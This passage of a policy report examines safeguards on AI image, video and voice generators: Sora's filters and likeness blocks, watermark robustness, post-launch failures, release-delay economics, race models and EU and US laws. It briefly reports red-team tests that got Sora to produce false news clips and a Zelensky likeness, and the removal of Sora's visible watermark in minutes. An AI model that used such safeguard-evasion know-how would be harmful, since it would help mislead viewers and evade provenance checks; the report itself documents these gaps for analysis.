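For sexual videos, the filters worked better when a real person would be the victim. The self-harm filter missed almost nothing but blocked more than one in 20 harmless videos. OpenAI did not give the number of tests in each category, so outsiders can't work out how uncertain the rates are.

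Companies' own figures are also hard to compare with one another. *VMDT* (2025), an outside set of tests for video models, found that closed models were generally safer than open ones, but that every model it tested was unsafe in at least one category.

### How moderating video differs from moderating text

A text filter can check every word of a message. Video contains far more material, so OpenAI's filters for the first Sora sampled two frames a second for child safety and one a second for deceptive election content. For a 20-second clip, the longest Sora made, that would be 40 and 20 frames respectively. Sora 2 added sound, which OpenAI checked through transcripts. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) cited greater realism, motion and audio as reasons for stricter rules than those for still images.

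Much of what makes a video deceptive also depends on context that the file doesn't contain. Fortune (2025) described a popular kind of Sora clip that imitated doorbell camera footage, such as an alligator approaching a child. Such a clip is a joke to viewers who know where it came from, but it misleads the rest. A written lie can also be hard for a filter to recognise, but the text being checked at least contains the claim.

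Video clips take time to generate, so a company can run slower, more careful checks in the meantime without making the user wait longer. It can also withhold the whole clip. A live voice model has no such pause, so GPT-4o's voice classifier has to work while the model is speaking.

### Blocking likenesses

That voice classifier has the best published result of any of these safeguards. In English it had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96, so about one in 25 of its alarms was false. In other languages its precision was 0.95.

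The task was unusually easy because the classifier had to recognise only a few preset voices. A video filter has to recognise any real person someone might want to imitate, including private people it has no picture of. OpenAI tried to reduce that problem in the first Sora by rewriting prompts to remove public figures' names and flagging requests that might misuse a likeness. In Sora 2, it moved closer to the approach it had used for voices by allowing cameos of people who had agreed to appear and blocking other real people.

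The block was imperfect at first. In *OpenAI's Sora*, written for the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) reported that one of their prompts produced videos resembling the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 10 October. The same prompt failed on 15 and 16 October, which suggests that OpenAI had fixed the problem within days. Similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

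### Provenance marks

Provenance marks can help people recognise a fake, but they do not stop anyone from making one. Companies commonly attach a signed record of a file's origin, using the C2PA standard. The record can hold a lot of detail, but it is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a website.

A watermark in the picture itself lasts longer. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder makes invisible changes to the finished picture, and a matching decoder looks for them. The mark also carries a short code that Google can use to tell models apart. The researchers wrote that perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive.

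Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking methods at a setting that wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked pictures. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures at that setting would mislabel a million of them. The platform would need a stricter setting, which would miss more of the marked pictures.

Google's SynthID watermark has worked in at least one prominent case. In 2026 a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms as a screenshot, and the watermark survived, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

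OpenAI adopted SynthID watermarks for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It also opened a public tool that checks files for its marks. If the tool finds none, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. OpenAI had added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, so waiting for SynthID would have delayed that release by about 14 months.

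Even then, the marks would have depended on social media platforms to read them and tell users. The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and all of them removed the record of its origin, according to the copy of the Post's report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled about a third of them. Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 files in March 2026 and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the files posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

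Whether platforms labelled a file depended partly on which company's model made it. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. A developer's effort can therefore help, but only on platforms that cooperate.

Public detection tools have also been slow to arrive. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of 13 companies had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

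Sora's visible watermark was weaker. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed it from a video in about four minutes with a free online tool, which left some blurring. But the watermark helped chatbots recognize Sora videos when it was present. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos, with and without the watermark, and asked two questions about each. The watermark reduced the share of tests in which Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made from 95% to 30%. ChatGPT's failure rate fell from 92.5% to 7.5%, and Gemini's from 78% to zero.

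### Monitoring and account bans

When a harmful video gets through, OpenAI relies on user reports, automated monitoring and human reviewers to find it. It can then delete the video and penalise the account, and the user can respond. Its staff also have a search tool for tracing a clip found elsewhere back to Sora.

These measures can stop a persistent user who would otherwise keep trying until a filter failed, but they can't retrieve a video the user has already downloaded. Enforcement is the safeguard that most needs real users to test it, and it has the least published evidence. In December 2024, OpenAI said it intended to track how well its enforcement worked, but neither Sora system card gives the number of accounts banned, the time OpenAI took to remove a video, or how often offenders came back with new accounts.

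### What Sora's early access changed

OpenAI used material from the nine months of early access to the first Sora to tune its filters. It built tests for nudity, violence, self-harm and election deception from early users' requests and red teamers' prompts, adding artificial examples where real ones were scarce. It then adjusted its blocklists and the thresholds at which its classifiers flag content. It also set stricter limits on uploads of people and removed visible watermarks for paying artists.

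About 300 people made more than 500,000 requests, which is enough to expose fairly rare faults. A fault that occurred once in every 10,000 requests would have appeared about 50 times. But the users were mostly artists and film-makers, few of whom had reason to humiliate a classmate or fake a news report, and more requests from the same people would not have changed that.

### What went wrong after Sora 2's launch

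OpenAI released Sora 2 by invitation in September 2025, but the app still had a million downloads within five days. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) quotes Altman as saying afterwards, "We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen."

OpenAI's first reversal was over copyright. It had let users make videos of fictional characters unless the copyright owners objected, and the results included SpongeBob as a Nazi. Within days, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more control, similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses.

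Users then made videos of dead public figures, whom OpenAI's rules on living people did not protect, including videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and saying racist things. Within three weeks of the launch, OpenAI blocked videos of King after his estate complained, and said that estates should have ultimate control over the likenesses of the dead, according to The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions*. Robin Williams's daughter had also asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

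The consent rule for living people also failed at times. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards together with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies (The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*). Many people who had willingly made cameos were happy for strangers to use their likeness but not to make it say offensive things, so OpenAI let them set written limits, such as no political commentary.

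Rubinson and Chomnalez tested Sora's defences against false news. They asked it for videos of 20 false claims then spreading online, excluding any about named public officials. It produced 16 of the videos, 11 on the first attempt. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Even 56% is far above the 4.5% of forbidden political persuasion that OpenAI's filters had missed in its own tests.

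The two tests measured different things. OpenAI's test used content it had already classed as forbidden, while many of NewsGuard's requests looked like ordinary news scenes. To block them, a filter would have to detect that the events shown had not happened. OpenAI's policy forbids misleading people, but its filters could enforce only part of that policy.

Watermarks did not reliably make up for this. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos presented as footage of police pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. The videos collected millions of views with the watermark still visible, and many viewers apparently believed they were real.

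OpenAI quickly tightened Sora 2's filters, which annoyed some users. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported complaints that almost every request now produced a violation error. Critics still thought the safeguards were too weak. Researchers told the Guardian that they had made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025). In November the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, Fortune reported.

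OpenAI later loosened one of its main limits. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced on 23 March that users could animate photographs of family and friends if they stated that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, but a user's statement is weaker evidence of consent than a recording by the person shown. The next day OpenAI said it was closing the app, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). This left about a month to learn from the change.

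### What more delay would have found

OpenAI could have found several of these problems before launch. In 404 Media's *Sora 2 watermark removers flood the web*, Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, called the rapid removal of Sora's watermark "predictable" because the same thing had happened to earlier models. Two NewsGuard analysts needed only 20 claims to show that the app would make fake news reports. A tester with a list of famous dead people would have needed only an afternoon to find the gap that affected King's family.

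A longer delay would have helped with these problems only if OpenAI had used it to consult different people. Altman wrote that the company had discussed the copyright question at length before launch. The people who later changed its mind were mostly outsiders, including estates, the actors' union and the owners of characters. OpenAI could have shown them the app under a confidentiality agreement and asked what they would object to. It would also have had to accept their objections, since it had chosen the opt-out rule for characters deliberately.

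Other problems depend on large numbers of people. Users shared prompts that got past the filters, so a method one person found could soon spread to many others. Clips moved to platforms where viewers had never heard of Sora. Very rare failures are also unlikely to appear until a model has handled many requests. A fault that occurred once in a million requests would have had about a 60% chance of never appearing in the first Sora's 500,000 early requests, but a popular app could produce it every day.

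Altman also said that people found the app more different from images than OpenAI had expected, and that the only way he knew to prepare society was to let people experience the technology. That is a fair argument for some public use, but not for a million downloads in five days. OpenAI issued the invitations and ran the servers, so it could have capped the number of accounts until its filters and complaints process caught up.

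## Whether one developer's caution matters when rivals release, and what the law adds

OpenAI could have capped the number of Sora accounts until its filters worked well enough, but people without an account could have used another company's video generator. Critics of unilateral caution raise this objection to almost every delay. They say a developer that waits loses customers and prevents little harm, because a rival soon offers the same ability to the same people. Whether they are right depends largely on how soon a rival does so and how many abusers already have another tool.

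### What a delay saves when a rival is close behind

Suppose a company is deciding how long to postpone a photo editor that some people will use to undress strangers. A simple formula estimates the harm that the delay avoids:

harm avoided = m × h × min(T, S)

Here h is the harm the release would cause each month, T is the delay in months, and S is the number of months until a rival offers the same ability. The term min(T, S) is the shorter of the two, and m is the share of would-be misusers who have no other tool in the meantime.

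In a hypothetical case, an AI editing tool would cause 100 incidents a month, and the company delays its release by 12 months. A rival releases a similar tool after four months, and until then half the misusers have no alternative. The delay avoids 200 of the 400 incidents expected in those four months, since the other half happen anyway with other tools. The last eight months of delay avoid none. Multiplying 100 by 12 would therefore overstate the benefit as 1,200 incidents avoided.

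The calculation estimates marginal risk over a limited time, and its result changes a great deal with S and m, the values a company knows least about. If the rival were two years away and nine in ten misusers had no alternative, the same delay would avoid 1,080 incidents. A company with a unique model therefore has a much better reason to wait than one copying a feature that its competitors already sell.

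Analysts can easily set m too low by counting everyone who could have found another tool, rather than only those who would have. Bots that undressed women in photographs had existed for years before xAI put an editing button on X. Nearly everyone who misused Grok could in principle have used one of those bots, but most probably would not have bothered.

### What the formula leaves out

Delay also deprives honest users of the product. A rival's launch limits that loss, just as it limits the harm the delay prevents, because after month four an illustrator can use the rival's editor too. The company's own losses continue for the full 12 months, and customers who get used to the other product may not come back. Once a rival has launched, further delay protects few people and mostly hurts the company, which gives it a strong reason to end the delay then, whatever it originally planned.

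The formula also assumes that a delay only postpones the release. If the company uses the time to build better filters, the benefit continues after launch. If the filters cut the monthly harm from 100 incidents to 60, and half of the 40 blocked incidents happen on other services instead, the company prevents 20 incidents a month for as long as it sells the editor. After ten months, that total equals the number of incidents the delay prevented by keeping the product off the market.

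S can also change. An announcement can shorten it by showing rivals what is possible, as when more than five groups rebuilt GPT-2 within six months. A leading company can lengthen it by showing that a consent check works and that customers tolerate it, because rivals then lose their excuse for not having one, and some may delay release until they do. Such norms are hard to quantify, and the cases below offer only modest evidence for them.

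The formula also leaves out liability, because it measures total harm in the world, while a court considers what one company did to one person. A company whose tool made the image can't expect to escape a lawsuit by arguing that another tool would have made it a month later.

### Why companies hurry even when they would rather not

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how rivalry reduces caution. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

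If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the losing teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the better chance of winning that a small cut in safety would bring against the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = µ / (e × n), capped at 1. If µ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

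Knowing more about one's rivals increases the risk of disaster. If the two teams in the first example can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team can then be only as cautious as its lead allows, and leads are often small.

The race to sell image and video generators is milder than the modelled race in one way, because several companies can succeed at once and coming second is still profitable. But it gives companies less selfish reason to be careful. In the modelled race, a disaster ruins the winner too. When someone abuses an image editor, the victim is usually a person in a photograph who never bought anything from the company.

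In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that companies spend too little on preventing harm to people other than their customers, because customers have much less reason to punish a company for products that hurt someone else than for products that hurt them. They wrote the paper at OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in stages that same year. Drug companies also benefit from being early, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make safety failures expensive for drug companies.

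Some researchers describe the choice facing AI companies as a collective action problem, in which all would do better if all were careful but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. Some invented payoffs for one company illustrate this.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 12 | 0 |
| Company releases early | 14 | 4 |

Two companies get 12 each if both wait and only 4 each if both release early. But whatever its rival does, each company gets more by releasing early. If a law or a court takes 3 from any company that releases early, that company gets 11 when its rival waits and 1 when its rival also releases early. Waiting is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait. With a penalty of 4, waiting is better at almost any level of trust. The penalty can be smaller than the harm to the victims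 and still change what companies do.

Askell and colleagues say five things make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger shared gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that breaks ranks, and a larger shared loss when nobody is careful. They recommend openness about intentions as a way to build trust. This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, because they modelled information about capability. A company that publishes the conditions it will meet before a release tells rivals about its intentions, while one that shows off an unreleased video generator mostly tells them how far ahead it is.

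Both papers assume that being first brings a sizeable advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that there may be none, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. For instance, Google offered image output in Gemini before OpenAI added it to GPT-4o, and the wait didn't shut OpenAI out of the market.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

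The clearest test of the competitive argument took place over less than six months in 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI announces DALL·E 2 and starts a preview for about 200 outsiders |
| June | DALL·E mini, an independent imitation later renamed Craiyon, spreads widely online |
| 12 July | Midjourney opens its image generator to the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting 1 million people from its waitlist |
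| Second week of August | Stability AI gives Stable Diffusion to researchers |
| 22 August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights |
| 28 September | OpenAI ends the waitlist |

The imitations were only partial substitutes. DALL·E mini made crude pictures with smeared faces, and Midjourney ran on its maker's own service, where staff could enforce rules. Stable Diffusion, however, resembled DALL·E except that Stability AI had "released the whole thing", so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home, according to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that it also lacked DALL·E 2's filters against pictures of public figures, and that just over a thousand researchers had early access.

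S was therefore about four and a half months, counting from DALL·E 2's announcement. OpenAI could not have extended that period even by keeping its waitlist for two years. Its filters still blocked requests for fake pictures of politicians on its own service, but after 22 August anyone with suitable hardware could make them with Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI ended its waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release, and many people assume the release prompted the decision. The timing fits that explanation, as does OpenAI's decision that September to let users edit photographs with faces, which it had banned in July.

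But OpenAI had been expanding access since May, and it announced the million invitations a month before Stability AI released anything to the public. OpenAI attributed the slow opening to its "iterative approach to deployment" and concerns about safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). The company also didn't drop every limit in response to the competition. Creative Bloq reported that people in some countries still couldn't sign up and other companies couldn't build DALL·E into their software.

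The dates alone can't show whether competition led OpenAI to open sign-up. They also need checking against the original announcements, since OpenAI's own timeline from September puts the July beta in June. An internal plan written before 22 August with a target date for open sign-up would suggest that competition didn't cause the move, while a plan drawn up in September would suggest that it did. Without either document, the most likely explanation is that competition brought forward a step OpenAI already meant to take, perhaps by weeks or a few months.

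There is better evidence that OpenAI's caution had little chance of slowing Stability AI. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich, who were building on an image-generation method they had published before DALL·E 2 appeared. Stability AI also favoured open release on principle, so OpenAI's example was unlikely to persuade it.

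### Voice cloning on sale while OpenAI waited

OpenAI's competitors were ahead of it in the voice market from the start. ElevenLabs, a start-up founded in 2022, opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, at most a few months after OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. Throughout OpenAI's 21-month limited preview, a fraudster could buy a similar tool elsewhere.

Within weeks of ElevenLabs launching its voice-cloning tool, users of the message board 4chan had used it to produce racist and violent speech in celebrities' voices. After the abuse became public, the company restricted cloning to paying customers, which made users easier to trace, but its cheapest plan cost only about $5 a month.

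A year later, a magician named Paul Carpenter used ElevenLabs' software to make the recording for the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. He told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible and began blocking voice clones of candidates in major American and British elections. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but the fine did not apply to ElevenLabs.

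These changes left large gaps. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four of them, including ElevenLabs', had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Customers typically only had to tick a box. After two years of bad publicity and a year of OpenAI's example, real consent checks were still not standard. OpenAI had recommended a "no-go voice list" in March 2024, and ElevenLabs introduced its block on candidates' voices at around the same time, but for its own reasons.

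By the formula, OpenAI's long preview prevented very little harm. The strongest objection is that ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people, and many who would never have opened an account with a specialist company might have cloned a colleague's voice if ChatGPT had let them. What happened with Grok makes this plausible, but no one has measured the effect for voices, and the available fraud statistics can't be used to measure it.

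### Seedance 2.0 and the closing of Sora

One rival, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, became more cautious with its video generator Seedance 2.0, mainly because outsiders objected. In February 2026, soon after the model appeared, ByteDance suspended a feature that used material showing real people. Meanwhile, a fake clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online, and American film studios accused the company of infringing their copyright. ByteDance halted the planned global launch in March. When it later released the model more widely, it blocked the use of real people's faces.

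Its next model seems to have kept some of these limits. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports on a study in which Seedance 2.5 refused to make deepfakes of the two actors or to use the studios' characters. This is a second-hand account on a Russian games site, and famous faces are the easiest to block, so the refusals don't show that the model would protect a private person whose photograph someone uploads. Users can also supply much more material than before. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), a single request can include up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips.

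In October, ByteDance gave 20 studios and directors early access to a 4K version of Seedance 2.5, as EconoTimes reported in *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026). Training for this version emphasised finer facial cues, so a limited preview makes sense on safety grounds, but it is also a good way to sell software to film studios.

The studios succeeded because they own valuable characters, employ lawyers and can sue wherever ByteDance wants to do business. In the formula, they lengthened S for users outside China, which OpenAI's consent rules for Sora 2 had not done. Few other victims of deepfakes have that power, and copyright rarely helps them because people hold no copyright in their own faces.

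OpenAI left the consumer video market that spring by closing Sora. Press reports attributed the decision mainly to computing costs and the company's wish to concentrate on fewer products, rather than to caution. The closure probably didn't prevent much misuse, because rival generators and open-weight models were already available and only people unwilling to switch were affected. It also removed one of the few large video services that asked for the consent of the people shown, and anyone who moved to a service with weaker rules posed a greater risk to others.

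### What the law requires, and when

A law can discourage every company from rushing a release, which no single company can do. Three recent sets of rules differ in whether they bind developers before a release or only punish someone afterwards.

| Law | Who has to act | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images; online platforms | Don't publish intimate images without consent; remove them within 48 hours of a request | After someone has made the image |
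| EU ban on nudification tools | Developers and users of AI systems | Don't put a tool on the market without adequate safeguards | Before release, with fines afterwards |
| EU marking duty | Developers of generative AI | Mark output as AI-made in a form that software can read | Before release, with fines afterwards |

The American law covers deepfakes as well as real photographs. According to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026), platforms must also remove copies, and victims can report platforms that don't comply. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month.

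The Take It Down Act changes little for developers because it doesn't require them to test an image model or delay its release. A developer has to remove images only if it also runs a platform, as X does. The law also depends on victims finding the images and knowing their rights, which may be why the FTC scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). Even if a platform meets the 48-hour deadline for removing a picture, a whole school could see it first.

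The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to bar developers from putting a system on the market if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate material of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. The ban also covers general image editors if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. It started to apply on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the flood of images from Grok.

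The law regulates the release of these abilities, and companies may still build and test them. A company must have good safeguards before it launches, but the law requires no further delay. No authority has to approve a system first, so the company judges its own safeguards and finds out later whether regulators agree. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

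The regulation gives a careful developer more influence than the formula allows, because it treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. Its examples include cleaning training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering output and detecting abuse. If one company shows that a better filter is practical, regulators can start to expect it from the others, and a rival that ignores it takes a legal risk.

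### Gaps in the European ban

The ban would not have covered many of the images that made Grok notorious. It applies to images of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, but not to realistic images of partly undressed adults whose intimate parts are covered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualised images included images of people in swimwear and underwear. A company could obey the ban and still let users make a realistic image of a stranger in a bikini, though other laws might apply.

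Small websites are another weak point. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The link was often indirect. Websites were actively hosting manipulated images of eight members, all women, while 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages that placed a link to a nudifying app beside their biography or portrait.

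Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, which the EU's strictest platform rules don't reach. The new ban does apply to small providers, but the fines may not deter them, and a site that hides its owners may never pay anything. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a small or medium-sized company faces the lower of the two maximum fines. For an app maker with €1 million in annual turnover, the maximum is €70,000.

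This is why the companies between app makers and users matter. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifying apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars too. Blocking an app from a store increases m, because fewer casual misusers have another tool within reach, though the app still exists.

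The ban's effect on open weights is uncertain. It covers output that people can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Several popular open image editors removed a woman's clothes from a picture on request, so they may fall under the ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that refuses until someone adds an adapter, which takes only minutes to download. If regulators call that a significant modification, a developer could legally publish a model that thousands of people then use for abuse. Under the regulation, corrective measures should also be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and no measure can recall a published file. Shultz and colleagues urge the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

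Proving consent is also difficult. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quotes an expert, Semenzin, who argues that the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove they had permission. Otherwise the victim has to prove they didn't give it, when the image is already circulating. But the ban fills a gap in the EU's older Digital Services Act. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the Act could cover Grok because Grok was built into X, but could not cover a standalone nudifying app.

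Suppose, with the earlier invented values, the ban forces every law-abiding rival to wait until it has proper safeguards, so S rises from four months to 12 or more. If offshore sites and open models still serve half the misusers, m stays at 0.5. A year's delay then avoids 600 incidents instead of 200, but half the harm still occurs.

### American disputes over banning the tool

Minnesota has also passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for the apps or for Grok but thinks xAI has a good case. He calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and argues that it violates the right to free speech. He objects more to the drafting than to the aim. The European ban has exceptions for medical uses, consent and clothed images, which may be partly meant to avoid the same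 complaint.

American courts could also push developers towards caution by making them pay for the damage their tools do. In another July post, Masnick described xAI as both defendant and plaintiff, since it had sued one of its users over abuse material made with Grok. A developer will save little money by waiting if the courts put all the blame on users. But if they hold developers liable as well, early release will carry the kind of penalty that made waiting worthwhile in the payoff table. Companies will start to take that penalty into account once they expect such rulings, even before a court issues one.

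### Marking duties

The EU's marking duty is broader than its ban on nudification tools and much less strict. Developers must make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable as AI-made, as far as technically feasible. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and those already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky writes that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose it. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this disclosure duty had no extra grace period.

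A voluntary code of practice tells companies how to comply. It creates no new duties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), but following it is an accepted way to meet the existing ones. If only one company marks its output, it may lose customers who want unmarked files to rivals, as OpenAI found when artists complained about Sora's visible watermark. Requiring every company to mark its output removes that disadvantage.

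Marking does little against voice fraud, because a parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone has no way to check for a watermark. The three laws in the table also do almost nothing to prevent such fraud before release. The EU's ban covers sexual audio but not a fake plea for money, and none of the three laws requires a company to check that the speaker has agreed before cloning an ordinary voice.
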